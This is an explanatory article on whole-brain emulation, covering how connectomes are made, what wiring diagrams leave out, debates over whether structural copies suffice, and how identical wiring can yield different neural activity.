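# Whole-brain emulation: what a simulated wiring diagram lacks, and whether evolutionary search could supply it

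## What is whole-brain emulation, and what does a wiring diagram record?

Whole-brain emulation is the proposal to build a computer model of a brain that matches the brain's parts and their interactions closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes a plan to scan the structure of a particular brain in detail, turn the scan into a software model, and run the model on suitable hardware. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on whole-brain emulation. The field's most visible successes so far are wiring diagrams, which now include one of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly.

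### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells, mostly on branches called dendrites, and sends signals along a fibre called an axon. Many neurons signal by firing, which means sending a brief electrical pulse down the axon when the voltage across the cell's outer membrane rises past a threshold. A firing pattern is the record of which neurons fire and when.

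Neurons act on each other at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, an arriving pulse releases a chemical, the neurotransmitter, which binds to receptor proteins on the receiving neuron and moves that neuron's voltage up (excitation) or down (inhibition). The synaptic weight describes how strongly a pulse pushes the receiving neuron and whether the push is towards or away from firing.

A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses between them. Making one requires a dead animal. Researchers fix the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, then cut it into very thin sections and photograph each one with an electron microscope. For an adult female fly, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, collected 7,010 sections on a continuous tape. For a male fly, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025),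 in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, used an ion beam to shave away the tissue layer by layer, and ran seven microscopes for 13 months. The images need to show very fine detail because the thinnest axons are only about 50 nanometres wide.

Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from one image to the next. An axon one millimetre long can pass through 50,000 images, so even rare mistakes break the trace. The program may split one neuron into several pieces or merge two neurons into one, and people have to find and repair these errors. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports that this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. Proofreading the male fly took about 44 person-years.

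The result is the shape and position of every traced neuron, plus the number of synapses from each neuron to each other neuron. Even the best maps have gaps. Berg and colleagues could assign both ends to a proofread neuron for only 40.1% of the synaptic connections detected in the male fly, compared with 18% in the female brain and nerve cord. The losses do not seem to distort the relative counts much, since Bates and colleagues found that normalised synapse counts between matching cell types agreed closely with earlier maps.

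Electron microscopy shows membranes well but gives little information about molecules, such as which receptors sit at a synapse or which ion channels (the protein pores that carry current through the membrane) a neuron has. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that these molecules determine synaptic strength and how readily a neuron fires. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue in a gel so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses. It can also label chosen proteins, but nobody has yet used it to map a whole brain at synaptic resolution.

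### Which connectomes exist

Whether a connectome counts as complete depends on whether it must cover a brain or an entire nervous system. The roundworm *C. elegans* has had a complete map since 1986, and researchers have added about ten more datasets from individual worms. Bates and colleagues also count the maps of the sea squirt *Ciona intestinalis* and the marine worm *Platynereis dumerilii* as complete, and the published version of their paper adds comb jellies. These animals have nervous systems of roughly a thousand to ten thousand synapses, while the fruit fly has about a hundred million.

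There are now several maps of the fly. The larva's brain was mapped first, in 2023; the version in *Target control of linear directed networks based on the path cover problem* has 2,952 neurons. FlyWire, a consortium of laboratories and volunteer proofreaders, published the adult female brain in October 2024. The adult maps of 2026 add the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, still joined to the brain through the neck. The male map is the largest whole-brain connectome to date, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

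| Animal | Part mapped | Neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *C. elegans*, hermaphrodite | Whole nervous system | 302 (often rounded to 300) |
| *C. elegans*, male | Whole nervous system | About 80 more |
| Fruit fly larva | Brain | 2,952 |
| Fruit fly, adult female | Brain | 139,255 |
| Fruit fly, adult female | Brain and nerve cord | 155,916, some only roughly proofread |
| Fruit fly, adult male | Brain and nerve cord | About 166,700 |

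No vertebrate is on the list. Schons expected the connectome of a larval zebrafish in 2026, but Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026) still described work on fish and mice as ongoing. The largest dense reconstruction from a mouse is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. This is less than one per cent of the brain, and most of the neurons have not been fully proofread. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, proofreaders had finished 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in a human sample of similar size.

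### Simulation and emulation

Following the 2008 roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any internal means. An emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. It may imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make up an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

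Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal version. Let a system have an internal state x that changes with its input I, and an output O that depends on the state:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own rules F and G simulates the system if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It is an emulation if F is also the same as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. No model could strictly meet this standard for a brain with chaotic dynamics, because tiny initial differences would grow until the model and the brain diverged. So they suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then behave as the brain might have behaved on another run.

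A model counts as "whole-brain" in the 2025 report if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain. A model can meet this threshold for scope and still represent the brain inaccurately.

The report names three capabilities that emulation requires: recording brain activity in a living animal to find out how its neurons behave, mapping the wiring, and building a model connected to a simulated or robotic body. Recording lags behind mapping. No one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution, and the best worm recordings capture about half. Datasets that combine activity and wiring from the same individual are very rare.

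### How much detail?

Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, adapted from a scheme John Fiala introduced at a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Level 1 represents only information processing, as in classical AI, and level 2 treats whole brain regions as connected modules. Level 3 represents populations of neurons and their connections, with activity averaged over time. Level 4 is the spiking neural network, which adds each neuron's firing properties and current state, and the changing state of the synapses. Level 5 adds ion channels, currents and voltages within the separate compartments of a cell, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites. Levels 7 to 9 add the quantity of each protein, how proteins assemble, and where they sit in the cell. Level 10 tracks single molecules, and level 11 tracks quantum interactions.

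The roadmap assumes scale separation, which means that at some level between atoms and the whole brain, a simple summary can replace all the finer detail without changing the larger behaviour. Computers have this property, unlike turbulent fluids, so a programmer can emulate an old machine by tracking its bits and ignoring the currents in its circuits. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level.

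An informal poll at the workshop put the required detail at levels 4 to 6, though two participants thought early emulations might need elements from levels 8 or 9. This was expert opinion in 2007, and the question is still open. Zanichelli and colleagues call it strictly empirical. Even level 4 requires more than wiring, because a connectome supplies the connections that a level 3 model needs but few of the firing properties and synaptic states that define level 4.

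### What a simple neuron model needs

The leaky integrate-and-fire model belongs to level 4 and is about the simplest description of a neuron that still produces pulses. The neuron adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge, and fires on reaching a threshold. For neuron i, with voltage Vᵢ:

τᵢ dVᵢ/dt = −(Vᵢ − Eᵢ) + Rᵢ Iᵢ(t)

Iᵢ(t) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ(t − dᵢⱼ) + Xᵢ(t)

The first term on the right of the upper equation is the leak, which pulls the voltage Vᵢ back towards its resting value Eᵢ at a rate set by the time constant τᵢ. The second is the input current Iᵢ multiplied by the cell's resistance Rᵢ. That current is the sum of the pulses sⱼ from every other neuron j, each multiplied by a synaptic weight wᵢⱼ and delayed by dᵢⱼ, plus any input Xᵢ from outside the network. When Vᵢ reaches the threshold θᵢ, the neuron fires, its voltage drops to a reset value, and it cannot fire again for a short refractory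 period.

The weight is the product of three factors, wᵢⱼ = σᵢⱼ nᵢⱼ qᵢⱼ, where σᵢⱼ is the sign (excitatory or inhibitory), nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, and qᵢⱼ is the average strength of one of those synapses.

| Quantity | Status in a connectome | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of synapses, nᵢⱼ | Readable | Software counts them in the images, with some errors |
| Sign, σᵢⱼ | Partly inferable | Software can predict the transmitter from the images, but its effect also depends on the receptor |
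| Push per synapse, qᵢⱼ | Partly inferable | Synapse size is a rough guide; the receptors are not visible |
| Delay, dᵢⱼ | Partly inferable | The images give the axon's length but not the speed of the pulse |
| Resistance, Rᵢ | Partly inferable | The images give the cell's surface area but not how leaky the membrane is |
| Time constant, τᵢ | Absent | Depends on ion channels |
| Resting, threshold and reset voltages; refractory period | Absent | Depend on ion channels and ion concentrations |
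| Duration of each push (the shape of sⱼ) | Absent | Depends on the receptors |
| Starting voltage, Vᵢ(0) | Absent | The tissue is dead |
| Outside input, Xᵢ(t) | Absent | Comes from the senses and the body |

The absent quantities are not small corrections. Suppose a steady input would, without any firing, hold a neuron 20 millivolts above rest, and let τ be 20 milliseconds. Ignoring the refractory period, and with a reset to the resting voltage, the time between pulses is

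T = τ ln[RI / (RI − (θ − E))]

With a threshold 15 millivolts above rest, T is about 28 milliseconds, so the neuron fires about 36 times a second. With the same wiring, lowering the threshold to 10 millivolts above rest doubles the rate, and raising it to 21 millivolts stops the neuron from firing at all.

Modellers estimate the unknown parameters by fitting, which means adjusting them until the model's output resembles recordings from real neurons. Where they have no recordings, they must guess from structure, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that this leaves many degrees of freedom unconstrained. The equation's weights are also fixed, so the model cannot learn, and it omits neuromodulators, the chemicals that alter how neurons and synapses respond.

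People who doubt that a connectome is enough often say that it records the brain's hardware without its software. Here "missing software" means everything besides wiring that determines what a brain computes: synapse strengths, cell properties, chemical signals, learning rules, stored state and innate goals. The analogy is loose, because a computer's program is separate from the machine and can be copied to another, whereas a synapse's strength is a physical property of the synapse. Much of the "software" is therefore also structure, but of a kind that electron microscopes do not capture.

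### Two tests of a model

Zanichelli and colleagues describe two ways to evaluate a finished model. One is to compare its predictions with neural activity that the modellers didn't use to fit it. A model with enough adjustable parameters can reproduce almost any recording it was fitted to, so only the unseen data are informative. The Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark, published in 2025, tests models this way with recordings of about 70,000 neurons from one larval fish.

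The other test is behaviour in a closed loop, where the model's outputs move a body and what the body then senses becomes the model's next input. This test is harder in that a small error in a turn of the head changes everything the model sees afterwards. But it is also easier in that a body can walk convincingly under the control of a network that works nothing like the animal's. The 2025 report therefore treats behaviour alone as insufficient evidence that a model has captured the underlying mechanism. For both kinds of result, it also calls for disturbing the model and the animal in the same way, for instance by silencing the same neurons, to see whether they respond alike.

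## What is the argument that copying a brain's structure is not enough?

The best-known statement of the argument is *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a short article that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves wrote for *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They were responding to the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to overtake human intelligence by about 2045, an event that he and others call the singularity. Allen and Greaves (2011) replied that the event was a very long way off, partly because a complete map of a brain would not be enough to make a working copy.

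### The bird and the complexity brake

The forecasting project AI Impacts, in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), broke the article down into steps. Slightly condensed, they are:

1. A machine with human-level intelligence needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. People could get that software by working out scientifically how the brain produces thought, by duplicating a brain, or by creating something equivalent from scratch.
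3. Duplicating a brain takes more than a good scan, because the people making the copy must also know how the parts behave.
4. Knowledge of that kind grows slowly and unevenly, and each advance makes the next one harder.
5. The scientific study of the brain and AI research from scratch both face the same obstacle.
6. So none of these routes will deliver the software by 2045.

The comparison with birds supports step 3. The economist Robin Hanson quoted the passage in *Allen & Greaves On Ems*, a post on Overcoming Bias, before answering it ("ems" are emulations). Allen and Greaves argued that a programmer who wanted to simulate a bird's flight in various conditions would need more than a full diagram of its anatomy, because the programmer would also have to know how everything works together. They thought neuroscience had already shown the same thing. In hundreds of attempts to link up simulated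 neurons and their chemical surroundings, for many organisms, modellers had always needed further knowledge to get an adequate model. They had to know what role the neurons played, how their connections changed, how groups of neurons turned raw stimuli into information, and how all this affected behaviour.

Step 4 is what Allen and Greaves call the complexity brake. As scientists look deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it, and their theories grow more complicated. Progress also comes in irregular jumps. AI Impacts lists examples from the article, including the discovery of long-term potentiation (a lasting strengthening of synapses after intense use) and of columns of neurons in the cortex.

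The complexity brake is mainly a claim about when a singularity might occur, since Allen and Greaves accepted that one might occur one day. AI Impacts judged that their article gave too little support even for conclusions about timing, because it offered no measure of how fast brain science or AI was progressing. Step 5 is also less convincing now, because researchers have since built very capable AI by training large networks without a deep theory of human cognition. But step 3, the one that matters for emulation, does not depend on any date.

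### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title the article played on. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces much of the rest of the reply, in which Kurzweil denied ever having proposed to simulate an entire brain from the bottom up without understanding how it processes information. He said the plan was to study in detail how each type of neuron works, find out how the brain's functional modules connect, and use the results to design intelligent systems.

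Kurzweil argued that researchers would not have to study every circuit separately. He estimated that the cortex contains about a billion pattern-recognising mechanisms, which he said must be highly repetitive because the genome is too small to specify each one. He also pointed to the billions of repeated patterns in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* sides mostly with Allen and warns against using the cerebellum to judge the complexity of the cerebrum, the much more varied structure that includes the cortex.

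Kurzweil's reply answers the complexity brake argument better than it answers the bird analogy. If circuits repeat, there is less to learn than Allen and Greaves feared. But a machine that borrowed methods from the brain would not be an emulation of any actual brain. Kurzweil largely agreed with Allen that a bare structural copy would not be enough, and both wanted to know what the parts do before building anything.

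### Three separate claims

People who say that copying a brain's structure is not enough may mean any of three things:

- **(a)** The wiring leaves too much open. Two brains with the same connectome could have different firing thresholds, synaptic strengths and chemical states, so the map does not determine what a model should do.
- **(b)** A working copy would not explain anything. Its makers could run it and still have no idea how it thinks.
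- **(c)** A brain has no level of description at which its "software" comes away from its physics, so a copy would have to include the physics.

Allen and Greaves's list of what modellers need to know mixes rules that a model must follow with explanations that it can run without. A model must include the rules for how connections change over time, because a copy without them could not learn. But it can run without anyone knowing what role a neuron plays in behaviour.

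These claims call for different responses. Researchers can try to measure missing parameters, and they may be able to do without a missing explanation. But if the software cannot be separated from the physics, no practical set of measurements would be complete.

### Can people copy what they do not understand?

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that modellers could emulate a brain without understanding why it is organised as it is. In their account, an emulation needs a database of the relevant low-level facts about a brain, and the local rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next. Knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and how it responds to signals is logically separate from knowing why it is organised that way. Suppose, for instance, that neurons firing in a shared rhythm help the brain bind separate features into one concept. If the rhythm arises from the properties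 of the neurons and their connections, a model with the right properties will produce it, even if the modellers do not know about binding.

Hanson similarly argued that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a bird's body would fly. Engineers built aeroplanes because, a century ago, they were much better at working out the principles of flight than at copying birds in detail. For Hanson, understanding helps a modeller decide what to leave out, so a modeller who can include everything doesn't need it, just as people can play a recording of a song without understanding the music.

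Comparing a copied brain to a recording is a weak analogy, because a recording only has to play back the same thing each time. A copied brain would have to respond to events the original never encountered, so it needs the rules that produced the brain's activity as well as a record of it. A modeller also has to measure every detail before including it, and a connectome does not capture every detail. Hanson's argument therefore replaces some of the need for theory with a need for more data.

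Sandberg and Bostrom describe this as a trade-off across their levels of detail. A coarse model needs little computing power but a lot of theory, because modellers who represent a brain region as a single module have to know what it computes. A model of individual molecules rests on basic mechanics, which physicists understand well, but it needs enormous computing power and data. Kurzweil's plan is near the coarse end and Hanson's is near the fine end. The roadmap's preferred levels are in between, where modellers need a good account of single neurons and synapses but no general theory of thought.

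They also concede that nobody could emulate a brain with no functional understanding at all. Researchers need theories to recognise which data are relevant, and some knowledge of what the whole brain does to tell whether the model is working. This is still much less than the deep scientific understanding of cognition that Allen and Greaves demanded, so claim (b) may well be true without preventing anyone from building an emulation. But the roadmap depends on an assumption it calls component tractability, which is that people can understand the parts, at the chosen level, well enough to simulate them accurately.

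### Does a brain have software that can be copied?

Claim (c) is more threatening because it casts doubt on whether any convenient set of parts exists. Euan McLean defends it in the essay *Is the mind a program?*, which argues against "practical computational functionalism". This is the view that a simulation of a human brain at some coarse level of detail could have the same conscious experience as that brain, while running at normal speed on a computer small enough to fit on the Earth's surface.

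McLean argues that this view requires a description of the brain that is simple enough for such a computer to run, is causally closed, and contains all the details of the experience. A description is causally closed if the description at one moment is enough to predict the description at a later moment, without any lower-level facts. The obvious candidate is a description of which neurons fire and when. McLean accepts that this is simple enough but denies that it is causally closed.

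Part of the argument is that brains evolved without selection pressure to separate software from hardware. Engineers separate the two so that the same program can run on different machines, but a brain never has to move its "program" to another brain. Separation also uses more energy. According to McLean, neuromorphic computers, which tie the hardware closely to the computation, can be 10,000 times more efficient than ordinary processors. Evolution also works by modifying whatever already exists. McLean compares it to a hurried programmer who patches lines all over a codebase instead of writing a clean new module.

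The other part of the argument concerns particular mechanisms. McLean's main example, taken from a 2022 paper by the philosopher Rosa Cao, is ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP also carries signals between cells. Outside cells it breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits neural firing and seems to be a main cause of sleepiness. Inside neurons it is a source of cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule that can help change a neuron's response in less than a second. McLean counts four ways in which fluctuations in ATP could affect firing. A modeller who includes ATP also has to include whatever affects its movement, such as electromagnetic fields and thermal fluctuations, so the model keeps growing. McLean concludes that practical computational functionalism is probably wrong.

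Readers raised several objections to the essay, including that even a laptop is not causally closed, since a loose wire can change what it does and no description of its software includes the wire. McLean agreed that closure comes in degrees, and restated the claim to be that descriptions of the brain are less closed than people tend to expect.

Another reader asked for evidence that some mechanism other than neuron firing plays a major part in the computation, and suggested that leaving out ATP fluctuations might just remove a source of error. McLean replied that each mechanism is unlikely to matter, but there are many of them. This reply has some force. With twenty independent candidates, each with a 5% chance of mattering, there would be about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one mattered. But a modeller can add a mechanism that turns out to matter. As another commenter pointed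 out, McLean's argument rules out emulation only if modellers would have to keep adding mechanisms until no computer could run the model.

How much molecular detail an emulation needs depends on the roadmap's assumption of scale separation, which is that large-scale behaviour can be predicted without tracking every small part. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, whose light comes from many atoms interacting with an electromagnetic field. A physicist can accurately predict how the light builds up and dies away without following the atoms. They suggest that modellers might likewise be able to track the concentrations of molecules in a brain instead of the individual molecules. If so, modellers would have to go down to level 6 of the roadmap to account for ATP, but not all the way to single molecules. The brain's tangled evolutionary history does not rule this out, because averages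 over very large numbers of molecules can be reliable even in a system nobody designed.

The energy argument is weaker than it looks, because an ordinary computer can simulate a neuromorphic chip, though more slowly and using more power. A brain whose hardware and software are entangled might therefore take a lot of power to emulate, but there would still be something to emulate. *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm* similarly argues that a mechanical adding machine runs an algorithm, binary addition, even though it is nonsense to ask which part of the machine is hardware and which is software. An article in The New Atlantis assumes that whole-brain emulation must identify the mind's program, the program's instruction set and the hardware that runs it. The adding machine suggests otherwise, since someone could copy it by recording the positions of its parts and the rules by which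 they move.

Hanson argues that evolution did have a reason to insulate the brain's computation from irrelevant physical changes. Brains process signals, and a signal processor works only if such changes do not disturb the signals. A biologist who commented on the Overcoming Bias post doubted that this applies to long-term memory, because alcohol and concussion can impair it. Another commenter answered that reading and writing memories is part of processing signals, so it must be robust too.

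There is some direct evidence that small events can have large effects. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron could influence an animal's sensory decisions. This is a problem for models that average over populations of neurons, but not for models that represent each neuron. A commenter on McLean's essay added that people can, under some conditions, see individual photons. That is less of a problem, because a model can treat a photon's arrival at the eye as an input. Neither example shows that molecular noise throughout the brain routinely changes what a person does.

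How good the copy has to be also matters. McLean confirmed in the comments that the target was the *same* conscious experience. Sandberg and Bostrom rank several less demanding criteria. The lowest two, a parts list and a complete scan, do not yet count as emulation. A "functional brain emulation" would show the basic activity of a brain, such as slow-wave sleep. A "species generic" one would have the full range of human behaviour and the capacity to learn, and an "individual" one would also keep most of one person's memories and skills. Sandberg and Bostrom list conscious experience separately and set it aside. One of McLean's critics would have accepted a simulation that differed from the original person no more than severe lack of sleep would change that person.

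McLean's essay gives reasons to expect that a description of neural firing alone will be too coarse, and that a faithful copy may need far more biochemistry than a spiking model has. But it does not identify a process that both changes behaviour by more than the brain's ordinary noise does and could not be replaced by a summary. Without such an example, claim (c) remains a possibility that only experiments can settle.

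### A microprocessor as a test case

Researchers can check some of these ideas on a computer chip, a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's game console. They tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience would reveal how the chip works.

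A team called Visual6502 had already made what amounts to the chip's connectome. They removed the casing with hot sulphuric acid, took 72 photographs of the silicon through a microscope, and traced the circuit using software and human labour. They identified 3,510 transistors this way and inferred another 1,018 from the rest of the circuit, because their images did not capture the layer that would have shown them.

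A simulation based on this map tracks the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor. Jonas and Kording used it to start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and it drew more than 250 frames of each. Nobody played the games because the simulation was too slow, at about 1,000 clock cycles per second compared with roughly a million for the real chip, and the team had not reconstructed the hardware for the controls.

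The wiring diagram would have been useless without knowledge of what a transistor does. Engineers know exactly how a transistor behaves. It has three terminals, and its inputs determine its output with no randomness. The simulation also needed the games' programs, which are stored in separate memory chips and are not part of the processor map. The same simulated wiring produced three different behaviours because the researchers gave it three different programs.

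Having a perfect working model did not make the chip easy to understand. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and 1,565 made no difference to any of them. Another 186 were necessary for only one game. These transistors perform elementary operations that are not specific to any game, but a naive researcher might mistake one for a "*Donkey Kong* transistor". Other methods were just as misleading. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. An algorithm for finding cell types in connectomes sorted the transistors into several types, although physically there was only one. None of these methods produced the account of registers, adders and instruction decoders that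 engineering students learn.

This evidence supports Allen and Greaves's claim that a map of the parts is not enough to make a copy work. The Visual6502 team needed a little functional knowledge to fill in the transistors they could not see, much as Sandberg and Bostrom would have expected. But the chip is also evidence that a working copy doesn't require a deep understanding of the whole. The simulation applies simple rules to each transistor, and it would work equally well if nobody knew what an adder was. Jonas and Kording call the connectome the crucial first step towards their simulation, but doubt that a connectome would let anyone understand a brain.

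The chip provides no evidence about claim (c), because its designers made it digital so that small variations in voltage would not matter. It is also much easier to copy than a brain. Its transistors were so uniform that what engineers knew about one applied to thousands, and the researchers could load its programs from separate files. Neurons differ in ways that electron microscopes do not show, and a brain stores memories in the same tissue that does the processing, so someone copying a brain would have to recover both the rules for processing and the memories from that tissue.

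## How can the same wiring produce different activity?

Engineers know how every transistor on the MOS 6502 chip behaves, but nobody knows most neurons that well. A neural circuit, even a model with only two neurons, can keep all its connections and still behave completely differently if its synapses change strength or its cells change their properties.

### Two neurons, three outcomes

The model ignores individual pulses and tracks each neuron's firing rate, measured as the difference from its resting rate. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two rates. Neuron 2 drives neuron 1 with weight a, and neuron 1 drives neuron 2 with weight b:

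τ dx₁/dt = −x₁ + a x₂

τ dx₂/dt = −x₂ + b x₁

The pair's activity, x, follows τ dx/dt = −x + Wx, where W is the table of weights. Without input, each neuron's activity fades with time constant τ. Input from the other neuron can raise or lower it.

To see what the pair will do, look for patterns that keep their shape and only grow or shrink, so that both rates change in proportion to exp(λt/τ). Putting this into the two equations gives (λ + 1)x₁ = a x₂ and (λ + 1)x₂ = b x₁. Multiplying them together gives (λ + 1)² = ab, so

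λ = −1 ± √(ab)

These are the growth rates, in units of 1/τ. A pattern dies away if its rate is negative and grows if its rate is positive. If ab is negative, the square root is imaginary and the activity oscillates. In the table, neuron 1 starts at a firing rate of 1 and neuron 2 at 0.

| Weights | Growth rates | Neuron 1 after τ | Neuron 1 after 3τ | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | −0.5 and −1.5 | 0.41 | 0.12 | Dies away |
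| a = 2, b = 2 | +1 and −3 | 1.38 | 10.04 | Grows |
| a = 2, b = −2 | −1 ± 2i | −0.15 | 0.05 | Oscillates as it decays |

All three rows have the same connection diagram, with one arrow in each direction. They could even have the same synapse counts. With ten synapses each way, the strength per synapse would be 0.05 in the first row and 0.2 in the second. The third row differs in sign, which software can often predict from the images, so someone working from a connectome would find the first two rows harder to tell apart.

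Cell properties can have the same effect as synaptic weights. If each neuron multiplies its input by a gain g before responding, the effective weights are ga and gb. A pair with a = b = 0.5 and g = 4 therefore behaves exactly like the pair in the second row.

Real neurons have a maximum firing rate, so the equations describe only the start of the growth. If the model includes this limit, the second pair settles at a high rate and stays there after the input ends. Although both pairs have the same wiring diagram, only the second retains a brief signal, which is a large difference in function.

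Models with realistic cells show even more variety. In *Exploring the relationships between neuronal parameters and network activity*, Doloc-Mihu and Calabrese (2012) studied two model neurons that inhibit each other, based on cells that help time a leech's heartbeat. They varied eight conductances, which measure how easily current flows through a type of ion channel or synapse, and simulated more than ten million versions of the pair. They sorted the results into ten kinds of activity, including steady spiking, silence and asymmetric firing.

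### Different circuits, same rhythm

Different weights can also produce the same activity. From the starting point in the table, neuron 1's activity depends on the weights only through their product ab. It follows the same curve if a and b are both 0.5, if a is 0.1 and b is 2.5, or if both are −0.5, so that the neurons inhibit each other. A researcher who recorded only neuron 1 could not tell these pairs apart. Biologists use the term degeneracy for cases where different sets of parameters produce the same activity or behaviour.

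The best-known demonstration comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. One of its outputs is the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts of pulses in a fixed order, about once every second and a half in the lobster. The AB/PD group sets the pace, followed by the LP neuron and then the PY neurons. The chemical synapses between them are all inhibitory, so LP and PY fire on the rebound, when the pacemaker's inhibition eases.

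In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested how precisely an animal has to set the properties of these cells and synapses to get the rhythm. They modelled each of the three groups of cells as a single neuron with eight kinds of membrane current, and connected the three neurons with seven synapses. For each synapse they tried five or six strengths, from zero to a level that almost fixes the receiving neuron's voltage. They also tried five or six versions of each neuron, all of which behaved realistically in isolation. This gives 135,000 combinations of synapse strengths and 150 combinations of neurons, or 20,250,000 circuits. Simulating all of them took several months on a computer cluster.

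The three bursts came in the right order in 4,047,375 of the circuits (20%). Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. They measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, and kept only the circuits in which every feature fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

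The survivors had very little in common. All 150 combinations of cells appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum of 100 nanosiemens. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the survivors and is also weak in real animals. Prinz and colleagues then tried a narrower target. They chose one circuit with a medium-speed rhythm and looked for others within 10% of it on all 15 features. In the resulting set of 633, most of the synapses still covered the full range.

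Their simulations also included five circuits that had identical synapses, strengths included, and differed only in their cells. In the first, LP fired continuously while the other two neurons were silent. The second had irregular bursts, in the third PY fired only on every other cycle, and in the fourth LP and PY fired in the wrong order. Only the fifth had the proper sequence. Even a connectome that gave the exact strength of every synapse would be the same for all five.

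The percentages depend on which cells and synaptic strengths Prinz and colleagues tried, so they are not the odds that randomly chosen parameters would work. Some of the successful circuits also have different wiring diagrams, because a synapse with zero strength is effectively missing. The study tested the circuits under one set of conditions, but a real ganglion has to keep working as levels of modulatory chemicals change. Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement could rule out many of the circuits.

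But the basic result doesn't depend on the details of their model. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) reports a similar finding for much simpler model neurons, whose equations resemble those of the two-neuron pair. In a small set of circuits with closely matching pyloric rhythms, seven of the 15 parameters varied across more than 94% of their permitted ranges.

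Degeneracy partly helps emulation, because a modeller may not need the exact value of every parameter. But it also makes a matching rhythm weak evidence that a model has the right parameters. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) explains that degeneracy is so common because a circuit has many more parameters than its output has independent features, so many settings must lead to the same output. Researchers can expose some of the hidden differences by disturbing the circuit. In the two-neuron pair, they could stimulate neuron 2 and measure the response in neuron 1. The response would be five times smaller with a = 0.1 and b = 2.5 than with a = b = 0.5, although the two pairs looked identical before the stimulation.

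Combining data from different animals can also produce the wrong activity. Suppose one animal has a = 0.1 and b = 2.5, and another has a = 2.5 and b = 0.1. In both, activity dies away at the same rates as in the first row of the table. Averaging the two animals gives a = b = 1.3 and a growth rate of +0.3, so activity keeps growing. In each animal the small weight offsets the large one, and averaging removes that offset. A modeller who took wiring from one fly, synapse strengths from a second and channel densities from a third could make the same kind of error.

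### One real circuit, several rhythms

The circuits so far have had fixed parameters, but in a living animal the parameters change constantly. Neuromodulators bind to receptors that set off chemical reactions inside a neuron, and these reactions alter its ion channels and synapses for seconds to hours. In the two-neuron model, a neuromodulator that raised the gain of both cells from 1 to 4 would turn the pair that loses a signal into the pair that holds it.

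The stomatogastric ganglion shows this in real tissue. It produces the pyloric rhythm continuously and the gastric mill rhythm, a slower rhythm for chewing, intermittently. The circuits for the two rhythms share many connections, and some neurons can switch from one rhythm to the other.

*Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* (2024) describes one such switch in the crab *Cancer borealis*. A neuron called LPG normally fires only with the pyloric rhythm, because electrical connections link it to the pacemaker. When the researchers bathed the ganglion in Gly¹-SIFamide, a neuropeptide (a modulator made of a short chain of amino acids), LPG fired with both rhythms, alternating between long bursts in time with the chewing rhythm and short bursts in time with the pyloric rhythm. They also had to silence the LP neuron, because the cell that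 naturally releases this peptide inhibits LP at the same time. The switch therefore required more than the peptide, but the ganglion's anatomical connections stayed the same throughout.

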